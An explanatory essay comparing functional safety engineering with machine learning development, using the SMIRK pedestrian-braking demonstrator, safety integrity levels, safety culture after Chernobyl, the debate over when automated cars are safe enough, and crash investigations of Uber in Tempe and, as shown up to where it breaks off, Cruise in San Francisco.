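# Functional safety engineering and machine learning development: two cultures and how to combine them

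## What are functional safety engineering and machine learning development?

Functional safety engineering deals with automatic control and protection, such as the electronics that shut down a reactor or keep a car's wheels from locking. Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on these functions working correctly, or failing in a predictable, safe way. The field's basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in parts in 1998 and 2000, with a second edition in 2010. Railways, process plants and car makers use adaptations of it.

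Machine learning development is building programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. To make a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, developers gather many images, mark the pedestrians, and run an algorithm that adjusts several million numbers until the program's answers agree with the marks. When the trained program is part of a larger system, it is called a learned component.

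Both kinds of work go into ordinary cars. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras and radar to detect a coming collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. By the end of 2023, twenty manufacturers had fitted it to at least 95 percent of their vehicles for the US market, according to a Reuters report in French, Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a binding standard, FMVSS 127. It requires new cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

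Manufacturers rarely publish the internal details of such a system, but a Swedish research consortium did so for a demonstrator named SMIRK. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives its requirements, data and test plan. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, where it brakes for pedestrians, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. It is still a good example to follow through both processes because its numbers are public.

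### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

The vocabulary of safety engineering comes largely from *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

The probability half of that definition has three parts: how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event then occurs, and how likely it is that the harm can be avoided or limited. For the braking car, these are how often a pedestrian is in its path, how often the system fails to react when one is, and how likely it is that the driver brakes or the pedestrian jumps clear. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes a hazard as a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for an accident. A car that has failed to recognise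 the person ahead is in a hazardous condition even if the driver then stops in time.

The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context. A safe product can therefore still hurt someone, which is why the guide recommends writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes tolerable risk as the result of a negotiation among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and says that the result varies by setting. The tolerable risk for an airliner differs from that for the same aircraft in military service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any passenger would now. The report also notes that the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was only 0.11 per million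 flights, which means that a person could expect to fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

Reliability is different from safety. *Safety* uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure is high makes the tank safer, even if its walls are thin. Engineers can build a safe system from parts that sometimes fail if they plan for the failures.

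### A functional safety assessment, from hazards to service

The planning follows a standard order, which the National Academies list as eight steps: hazard analysis, risk assessment, mitigation, safety requirements, design, verification and validation, maintenance and monitoring, and certification with its documents.

Hazard analysis can run in two directions. Engineers may start from a possible fault, such as a wrong output from the pedestrian detector, and work forward to its possible effects, usually with failure mode and effects analysis. They may also start from a hazard and work backward to its causes with a fault tree. If a car does not stop, for example, the cause might be a missed detection, a bug in the speed controller or worn-out brakes. Neither direction guarantees a complete list. SMIRK's developers held a workshop with every organisation in the project and identified two categories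 of hazard. The system fails to brake for a person in the first, which they call a missed pedestrian, and brakes hard for no good reason in the second, ghost braking.

Borg and colleagues then rated the risk of each hazard. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, with a high risk of death, but the situation as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as slightly less severe, though it too can kill, and gave it very low controllability, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. That low controllability makes ghost braking a serious hazard too, although most people would expect the missed pedestrian to dominate the analysis. The developers concluded that each hazard needed its own safety requirements.

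If a risk is not tolerable, engineers reduce it and reassess it until it is. ISO/IEC set a fixed order of priority for doing this, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Design comes first because even good guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. In the braking car, a lower top speed would be inherently safe design, a device that blocks doubtful braking commands would be a protective device, and a warning in the owner's manual would be information for users.

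SMIRK has a protective device of this kind. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, the camera image goes to the learned detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a runtime monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data and whether the detection is physically plausible (a pedestrian in mid-air, for example, is not). The car brakes only if both checks pass, and always at full power.

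The requirements express all this in testable form. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The requirements below it set numerical targets for the detector. It must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 percent, miss no more than 7 percent of those within 50 metres, and produce false detections at a rate of at most 0.1 percent per image. In 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

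These numbers hold only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developers designed the system. SMIRK's ODD is narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 78 metres in four seconds.

After designing a system, engineers verify and validate it. Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that it is fit for its purpose. A car could pass every test in its specification and still fail validation because the specification omitted people who kneel in the road to pick something up.

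After the sale, operators maintain the system and watch it for anomalies, and every change is recorded. Regulators also watch for problems. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking news report from November 2026, describes an investigation, open since May 2023, into automatic braking on certain Freightliner trucks. It followed 18 complaints of ghost braking on real roads, meaning that the trucks braked with no obstacle present. In some of the incidents, the truck stopped completely in its lane.

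### The V-model and the four safety integrity levels

Engineers usually draw this process as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through system design to the detailed design of each component, and implementation sits at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests, each checking the work at the same level on the left. Component tests check components against their designs, and system tests check the system against its requirements. The National Academies explain that the purpose is to catch errors early, because an error found late costs far more to fix than one found at the requirements stage.

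SMIRK's test plan follows this structure, although the project went through the cycle several times. The developers test the detector alone against the numerical requirements, then test the whole braking system in driving scenarios. Varying the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction, along with the car's speed, gives 2,430 combinations. The developers picked 25 that together cover every pair of values. Another 13 scenarios, out of a possible 324, put cones, cubes and similar shapes in front of the car, and the system should not brake for them.

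The work each function needs depends on how much risk it has to remove. IEC 61508 grades this with four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. The National Academies give traffic lights at a junction as a plausible SIL 1 case and the electronic flight controls of an airliner as SIL 4. Each level has a numerical band for dangerous failures. If the function has to act no more than once a year, engineers use the probability that it fails dangerously when needed. If it acts more often, or all the time, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from the 2010 edition, as reproduced by the certification body Intertek (2026).

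| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Each step up the table cuts the permitted failures by a factor of ten. The gas tank example shows how an engineer chooses a level. Suppose the tank's pressure would reach bursting point once in ten years without protection, and the tolerable frequency of a burst is once in 5,000 years. An electronically controlled vent then has to make bursts 500 times rarer, so it may fail on at most one demand in 500. That is a probability of 0.002, which is within the band for SIL 2. In the hourly figures, the upper limit for SIL 3 is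 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of continuous operation.

A safety function needs more than a low enough failure rate to qualify for a SIL. The standard also requires minimum levels of redundancy and evidence of a disciplined design process. This evidence matters most for software, which does not wear out and fails only because of mistakes people made when building it. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to brake, and never to a camera or a program alone.

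Car makers use ASIL, the automotive version of these grades, so the table does not apply directly to the running example, but it does help distinguish the two hazards. A missed pedestrian is a failure on demand, since it can happen only when someone is in the way. Ghost braking can happen in any hour of driving, so its natural measure is a frequency.

### How developers build a learned component

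Machine learning developers start with examples. In supervised learning, the usual method for building a pedestrian detector, each training image has a label that gives the correct answer. A person normally makes the label by drawing a box around each object and naming it. The National Academies warn that missing or badly placed boxes and gaps in the collection of images can damage the model's performance. Models also learn accidental patterns in the data. One model meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

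Borg and colleagues took their images from the simulator, which also supplied exact labels. They had eight human figures move across and along a virtual road at different speeds, angles and distances, with 616 scenarios for each figure and 4,928 in total. Another 100 scenarios showed simple shapes such as spheres and pyramids.

Training means adjusting the model's parameters to make a loss function as small as possible. The loss function is a formula that scores how wrong the model's answers are. SMIRK uses a common one, binary cross-entropy. If *y* is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for none, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a pedestrian, the loss for one answer is

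loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

When a pedestrian is present, the loss is about 0.1 if the model outputs 0.9 and 2.3 if it outputs 0.1. For each small batch of images, the training algorithm computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the average loss, then moves all of them a little in that direction. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters, and training went through the data ten times in batches of eight images. The formula assigns the same loss to a confident miss as to an equally confident false alarm, and it does not include the severity and controllability ratings from the hazard workshop.

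A model with millions of parameters can partly memorise its training images, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore measure error on held-out data, which was not used in training. SMIRK's team made three separate sets. They built the model with the first, tested it themselves on the second, and kept the third for engineers from another company who had not helped develop the model. The training images contain two men and a woman in office or casual clothes, while a child and a construction worker appear only in the final set. That set therefore tests whether the detector has learned to detect people in general or only those three.

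Developers need a convention for counting a pedestrian detector's errors. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian it detects, and the developers divide the area where this box overlaps the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. A result of 0.5 or more counts as a correct detection. One published example scored 0.4 because the detector's box was much too large, so it counted as a false positive, even though braking for the person inside the box could have been the right thing to do.

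The last setting is the confidence above which the system treats a detection as a pedestrian. The team set it at 0.448 after looking at 27,843 images, to meet the limit on false detections with a margin. A developer can set this threshold in a minute, but raising it reduces one hazard, ghost braking, and increases another, missed pedestrians. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

Development continues after release. As road conditions change, the data a model receives in use drifts away from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. For example, a detector trained on summer images may have to work in snow, or a kind of vehicle that didn't exist when the training data was collected may become common. The National Academies describe an outer loop for such cases, in which developers collect new examples, retrain the model and adapt the rest of the system to it for as long as the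 product is in use. MLOps is the practice of doing this continuously, with much of the training, testing, releasing and monitoring automated.

### The question before release

A safety engineer does not approve a product for release until the people who want to release it have shown that the remaining risk is tolerable. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The limit on tolerable risk comes from outside the product.

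A machine learning developer asks whether a new model performs better than the previous one, which a test on held-out data can show in an afternoon. Suppose the current detector misses five pedestrians in a hundred and the new one misses four. The developer sees this as a reason to release the new detector. A safety engineer cannot tell from those two figures whether either miss rate is low enough, and will also point out that the new detector is a different component, so some of the evidence for the old one no longer applies.

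A similar disagreement is under way over the US automatic braking rule. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give large manufacturers until September 2031 to comply, two years more than before. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown systems performing poorly at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), and safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. Land Line quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that automatic braking already "prevents countless crashes" and that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Both can be true, because a car with the system can do better than a car without it and still fall short of a standard the regulator set in advance. Passing a track test is much weaker than showing that a risk is tolerable, but both involve a fixed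 standard that a car can fail to meet even if it improves every year.

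## How do the two cultures differ, and where did the differences come from?

Safety engineering developed in industries where a single failure could kill hundreds of people, so it made sense for engineers to demand proof of safety in advance. Machine learning developers learned to release, measure and improve, which was also reasonable because failures in their products usually wasted a few seconds of someone's time.

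### Safety culture after Chernobyl

In 1986, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on that April's reactor explosion at Chernobyl. The term spread, but people meant different things by it, so the group published a definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4. It defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make the safety of nuclear plants an "overriding priority" and give each safety issue the attention its importance calls for.

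The group expected everyone in the industry to reply that they already did all this, so it added an appendix of more than a hundred questions. These show what the group had in mind better than the definition does. The questions include what standing the senior safety manager has compared with the heads of other functions, how often production demands interrupt scheduled training, and what an operator would do if a step in the written procedure looked wrong.

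INSAG-4 emphasises independent review. A large organisation should have an internal unit that monitors its safety work and reports to senior management. Competent people from outside the normal chain of command should also review the plant's practices regularly. Those who run a plant have schedules to meet and are used to its oddities, so they are badly placed to judge their own habits.

The group also said that bonuses should not depend on output alone. Staff should report their own errors, even harmless ones, and managers should learn from the reports. Managers should still discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that teaches people to hide mistakes.

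Staff also need the authority to stop. INSAG-4 tells them to stop and think when they meet something unforeseen, and to follow the procedure even when they know a quicker way. People will stop only if doing so does not count against them. An idle reactor loses money every day, and INSAG-4 says managers should use a delayed restart to show that safety comes first.

These practices put the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate the system. Suppose a technician sees a pressure reading that nobody can explain. In a good safety culture, the operator shuts the plant down until they can explain the reading or show that it does not matter. If the technician had to prove that the plant was dangerous, it would keep running, because one odd reading proves very little.

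Other industries took up the term "safety culture" without agreeing on its meaning. There is still no universal definition, according to *What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body. The guide includes "The way we do things around here", a business federation's 1990 attempt at one.

The car industry got its own adaptation of IEC 61508, ISO 26262, in 2011. The textbook *Automotive System Safety* summarises the standard's idea of safety culture as lasting values and attitudes that lead an organisation to put safety ahead of competing goals. An annex to the part of the standard on management (ISO, 2011) gives paired examples of bad and good signs for evaluating a safety culture. In a poor culture, cost and schedule always take priority over safety, the reward system favours people who deliver on time, reviewers are influenced by those whose work they review, and dissenters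 get a reputation as troublemakers. In a good culture, records show who made each safety decision, reviewers are independent, and the organisation penalises people who take dangerous shortcuts.

Another bad sign is heavy reliance on testing at the end of development. A team that trains a detector and then judges it by a test score would have to justify that approach.

ISO 26262 requires stricter review as the risk rises. For functions at ASIL D, the highest automotive grade, the functional safety assessor must be independent of the department that made the product, in management, resources and release authority, and can recommend rejection.

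In *A method for quantitative measurement of safety culture based on ISO 26262*, Khabbaz Saberi, Benders and colleagues (2018) describe safety culture as relatively new in automotive research and development, and call for improvement after recent incidents with faulty software and hardware. A car maker's own engineers may therefore be nearly as new to safety culture as the machine learning developers who join them.

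### Benchmarks, conferences and consumer software

Machine learning researchers organise much of their work around benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can compare a new method with earlier ones. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network called AlexNet failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years, most computer vision researchers had switched to deep learning, the approach AlexNet used.

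A safety engineer may wait years for an operating record to show whether a design was sound, while a machine learning researcher can get a benchmark result the same day. The drawback is that researchers work on whatever the benchmark measures. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) revisit the 2012 contest, which is commonly cited as a cause of deep learning's rise, and argue that values shape such shifts in the discipline. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), an undue emphasis on performance leads later research to pursue performance even more.

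Fast publication strengthens the habit of judging methods by benchmark scores. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences and often post their papers online before peer review, so other groups can start building on a result within days. A higher score on a known benchmark is easy to explain to a busy reviewer. A hazard analysis has no obvious place in such a paper, because the method usually isn't part of a product yet.

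Much of the money and data for machine learning came from consumer software. If a photo app tags the wrong friend, the user corrects it, and the company can ship a better version that night. Looking for every rare error before release would cost such a company more than the errors do. Facebook's motto until 2014 was "Move fast and break things", which is reasonable when failures do little damage. The same companies had huge collections of data left over from their ordinary business. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that developers still often train on data of this kind, which nobody collected for the setting where the system will be used.

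The best evidence on what machine learning as a field says it values comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 of the most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, line by line and noted every attribute that a paper presented as a merit. They identified 59 of these values, and the most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. In the study's first version, performance appeared in 87 percent of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. Only 15 percent explained how the project connected to a need in society, and only one paper discussed its project's potential for harm.

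*Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, has more on the method. The papers date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and the annotators analysed more than 3,500 sentences. Two people independently annotated 40 percent of the papers, and their agreement gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

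The agreement score is 0 for pure chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A score of 0.61 is just high enough to count as "substantial" on the usual scale, so small differences between the values mean little. The gap between 87 percent and 1 percent is far too large for annotator disagreement to explain.

The study is still limited evidence about people who build products. Highly cited papers are unusual by definition, and researchers may worry about harm without discussing it in an eight-page paper. The sample also ends in 2019. NeurIPS began asking authors for a broader impact statement in 2020, so newer papers would probably contain more about harm, though not necessarily because researchers worry about it more.

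### The divide that the National Academies found

The most important finding of the National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems was that the two communities have "different methods, standards, and cultures that must be reconciled". The committee found minimal interaction between them and wrote that machine learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they cover physical systems such as vehicles and surgical robots, but not chatbots.

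The committee's chair, George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict a system's domain until they can reach the required performance, while machine learning researchers want a model that "generalizes across all environments". The braking demonstrator SMIRK, for example, works only on an empty rural road in clear daylight. A machine learning researcher would probably see that restriction as a weakness to overcome in the next version, but a safety engineer needs it to make any claim about SMIRK.

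Another difference is that image recognition researchers have concentrated on single components, as the National Academies note, while safety engineers assess whole systems. A safety engineer can accept a mediocre detector if the radar and a runtime monitor catch its mistakes, but even an excellent detector isn't enough if the brakes respond too late. The National Academies committee also wants better learned components, but it says that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap between benchmark accuracy and safety targets, so engineers must also design the rest of the system to cope with errors.

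Rare events cause the sharpest disagreement. Dietterich, who served on the committee, says that machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy and safety engineering on the worst case. Suppose 10,000 test images each show one pedestrian, and 100 of those pedestrians are using wheelchairs. One detector misses 400 people, including 4 wheelchair users. Another misses 300 people, including 60 wheelchair users. The second detector scores higher on the benchmark, 97 percent to 96, even though it misses most of the wheelchair users. Training has the same bias because the algorithm lowers the average loss, which 100 images in 10,000 barely affect.

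The two cultures differ less on uncertainty than they appear to. Machine learning researchers assume that every prediction is an approximation, and some of them work on measuring how uncertain each one is. Safety engineers want a rule for what the system does when it is uncertain. Frueh describes an example from the committee's report that uses both. When the learned component in a self-driving car reports high uncertainty, the car slows down and takes more pictures. Current models don't estimate their uncertainty well enough for this, because they have difficulty detecting when an input is unlike anything in their training data.

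Both communities also learn from failures, but in different ways. If a detector misses a cyclist at dusk, a developer will typically collect more images of cyclists at dusk, retrain the model and check that the score has gone up. A safety engineer wants to know why the hazard analysis left out cyclists at dusk, why no other part of the system caught the error, and what else the same oversight might have affected. Under INSAG-4, plants should analyse every significant event with the staff involved. Jonathan How of MIT, another member of the committee, wants companies to be similarly open about machine learning and report near misses as well as accidents.

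### "Risk-averse" and "opportunity-oriented"

Functional safety rests on tolerable risk, so its engineers are always deciding how much danger to accept. Even letting an airliner take off means accepting some risk. The labels "risk-averse" and "opportunity-oriented" therefore don't fit the two cultures very well. INSAG-4 tells regulators to recognise "the inevitable residual risk" and not to stifle innovation by insisting on old methods. It also asks them how many project delays their own unclear rules have caused. The National Academies add that a society can set tolerable risk too low as well as too high, and that innovation suffers when it is too low.

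Machine learning has a substantial literature on making models robust and safe. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), who work on safety at McMaster University in Canada, tried to measure how substantial it is. They initially suspected that developers had rushed to deploy machine learning without thoroughly examining whether it created dangers that nobody could yet detect or control.

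They went through papers from 2015 to 2020 in 16 journals and conferences on safety, software engineering and machine learning, looking mainly for titles that combined a word such as "safety" or "risk" with a machine learning term. They found 140 relevant papers, some of which belonged in more than one group:

| What the papers do | Number |
|---|---|
| Use machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems | 38 |
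| Examine the safety of systems that contain learned components | 36 |
| Use machine learning as a tool for analysing safety, for example in studies of shipping accidents | 74 |

If there had been a rush to use learned components, there should have been many more papers on using them than on checking them. Askarpour and colleagues found 38 on using them and 36 on checking them, a result they called surprising and "too good to be true". They suspected that their search had missed papers on use, because a paper on steering a car with a neural network may never mention safety. So they searched two vehicle conferences for machine learning terms alone. Over six years, one conference had no papers on the safety of learned components and the other had a couple, compared with far more on using them. They concluded that the hypothesis of a rush "would have been true prior to 2020", when safety papers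 increased, and that the imbalance remained in automotive research.

The numbers do not really support a conclusion either way. The main search favoured papers that mention safety. The vehicle search had the opposite bias, since researchers who study the safety of a car's detector may well submit their papers to a safety conference. The counts are also rough. When Askarpour and colleagues split them by community, the groups add up to 41, 41 and 76. Their 140 papers include two on "safe screening rules", which discard variables from a regression and have nothing to do with physical harm. A count of papers also cannot show what companies have put on the road.

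The machine learning venues published 19 papers on the safety of learned components, and the safety venues published 15. At least in these venues, machine learning researchers were doing as much of this work as safety researchers were, which fits badly with the survey's own remark that machine learning researchers tend to ignore the effect of their methods on safety.

When evidence is missing, safety engineers hold the product back by default, while machine learning developers try it and find out. Which default is better depends on the consequences of a mistake, the consequences of a delay, and whether anyone can get the evidence without releasing the product.

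### The cost of waiting

The strongest argument against holding back automated cars comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It estimates how many people would die on American roads if regulators kept the cars off them until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarizes the results. In one scenario, consumers can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The cars improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators insist on near-perfection and sales start in 2040. Drivers then switch faster, and the cars account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000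 lives.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every one of them, and in most it saved more in the short term too. A much simpler formula than their model shows why:

lives saved in a year = *D* × *f* × *s*

Here *D* is the number of road deaths there would be each year without automated cars, *f* is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and *s* is the fraction by which they reduce deaths per mile. If *D* is 37,000, roughly the US figure for 2016, automated cars save 185 lives a year when they drive 5 percent of the miles and are 10 percent safer. When they drive 80 percent and are 90 percent safer, they save about 26,600. Introducing mediocre cars early helps almost entirely by bringing the years of large savings forward, because buyers take decades to replace their cars and, in RAND's account, the software improves faster the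 more miles it drives.

The case for an early start follows almost directly from the assumption that *s* is above zero from the first day. If it is, starting early only adds years in which the cars save lives, and waiting can save more lives only if it makes the cars improve or sell faster. The real disputes are over whether *s* is above zero, whether anyone can know that in advance, and whether *D* × *f* × *s* is the right thing to maximise.

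Kalra herself acknowledged that one bad crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the right standard was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said he had no influence on the report.

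A safety engineer's best reply begins with the difficulty of knowing *s*. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) grants that "safer than a human driver" could be a reasonable goal, but asks how a company can decide before release whether its car will meet it. Philip Koopman, a co-author of that paper who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, writes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about fatality rates. Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead. A new robotaxi with every modern safety feature, driving slowly on good roads, should not get credit for beating an average that includes drunk drivers and twenty-year-old cars. And each software update can improve or worsen the safety record of every car at once.

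Koopman's other objection, which would hold even if the numbers were perfect, concerns who is killed and how. He imagines a country where all cars are automated and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this. In a milder example, robotaxi passengers are never killed, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths would fall by almost half, but people who cannot afford the ride would bear the added risk.

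Koopman concludes that a car should have to meet several requirements. It should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, shift no substantial risk onto any identifiable group, obey the traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, and have no unresolved defects of the kind that leads to a recall. Exceeding one requirement does not make up for failing another. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which he also co-wrote, likewise argues that a lower net risk is not enough.

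Koopman also criticises the car industry's traditional safety criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk. He argues that, in practice, a car passes unless someone can identify a specific defect. He imagines a city full of automated cars that drive like an average 18-year-old. They have no defect that an engineer could find and fix, so they pass, but the roads become more dangerous. Only crash statistics, the evidence that machine learning developers favour, would reveal the problem.

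Koopman and Kalra disagree less than the slogans suggest. Koopman does not demand perfection and sees no reason to delay a car that meets every limit, while Kalra wants cars kept off the road until they are safer than human drivers. They disagree about which limits to set, but any limit requires a way to tell whether a car has met it, and in 2017 RAND's researchers said that no accepted method existed.

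## What have accidents and operating records shown about each culture?

Crash investigators can reconstruct what a company built, what it already knew and who was supposed to be checking, though they cannot determine whether a whole fleet is safe enough. They have produced detailed reconstructions of crashes involving an Uber test car, a Cruise robotaxi and two Boeing airliners. Waymo's robotaxis provide another kind of evidence, a long operating record.

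### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo converted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, hit her at 39 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, published the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

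| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
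| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Warning sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new classification | Operator takes the wheel |

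The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Over four seconds it collected enough sightings to trace her path across the road, but it never used more than a small part of them. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back the brakes for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it gave the operator no alert at the start of that second. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded a warning and planned to slow down gradually. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms and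 the violent manoeuvres they would cause, a hazard that the developers of SMIRK, the braking demonstrator, called ghost braking. Uber reduced this hazard by relying on the operator to respond when the system missed a pedestrian.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react. It also cited research across many industries showing that people are very poor at watching for an automated system's rare failures, and that they get worse as the system gets better.

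About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators in each car to one, which let it run more cars, and gave the remaining operator a tablet for logging events. Cameras already recorded the operators' faces, but supervisors seldom watched the videos. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

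The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, which made the results look better, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy and a standard Volvo, and the car either stopped in time or slowed substantially. After the crash Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out the braking priorities with Volvo and left the factory system on.

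The organisational findings are at least as bad. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. Uber's training course for operators covered jaywalking pedestrians, and operators said they routinely met them on the road. So the people who ran the course knew about a hazard that the software's design left out. One of the main purposes of a hazard analysis is to get such knowledge into the design.

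The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber then made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This result is weak evidence of general improvement, since the developers had spent months studying this one crash. The more promising change was a safety department independent of the development teams and led by experienced safety managers. Uber expected its full safety management system to take four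 to five years to put in place.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the far crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, ran over her and stopped, then started driving again with her underneath.

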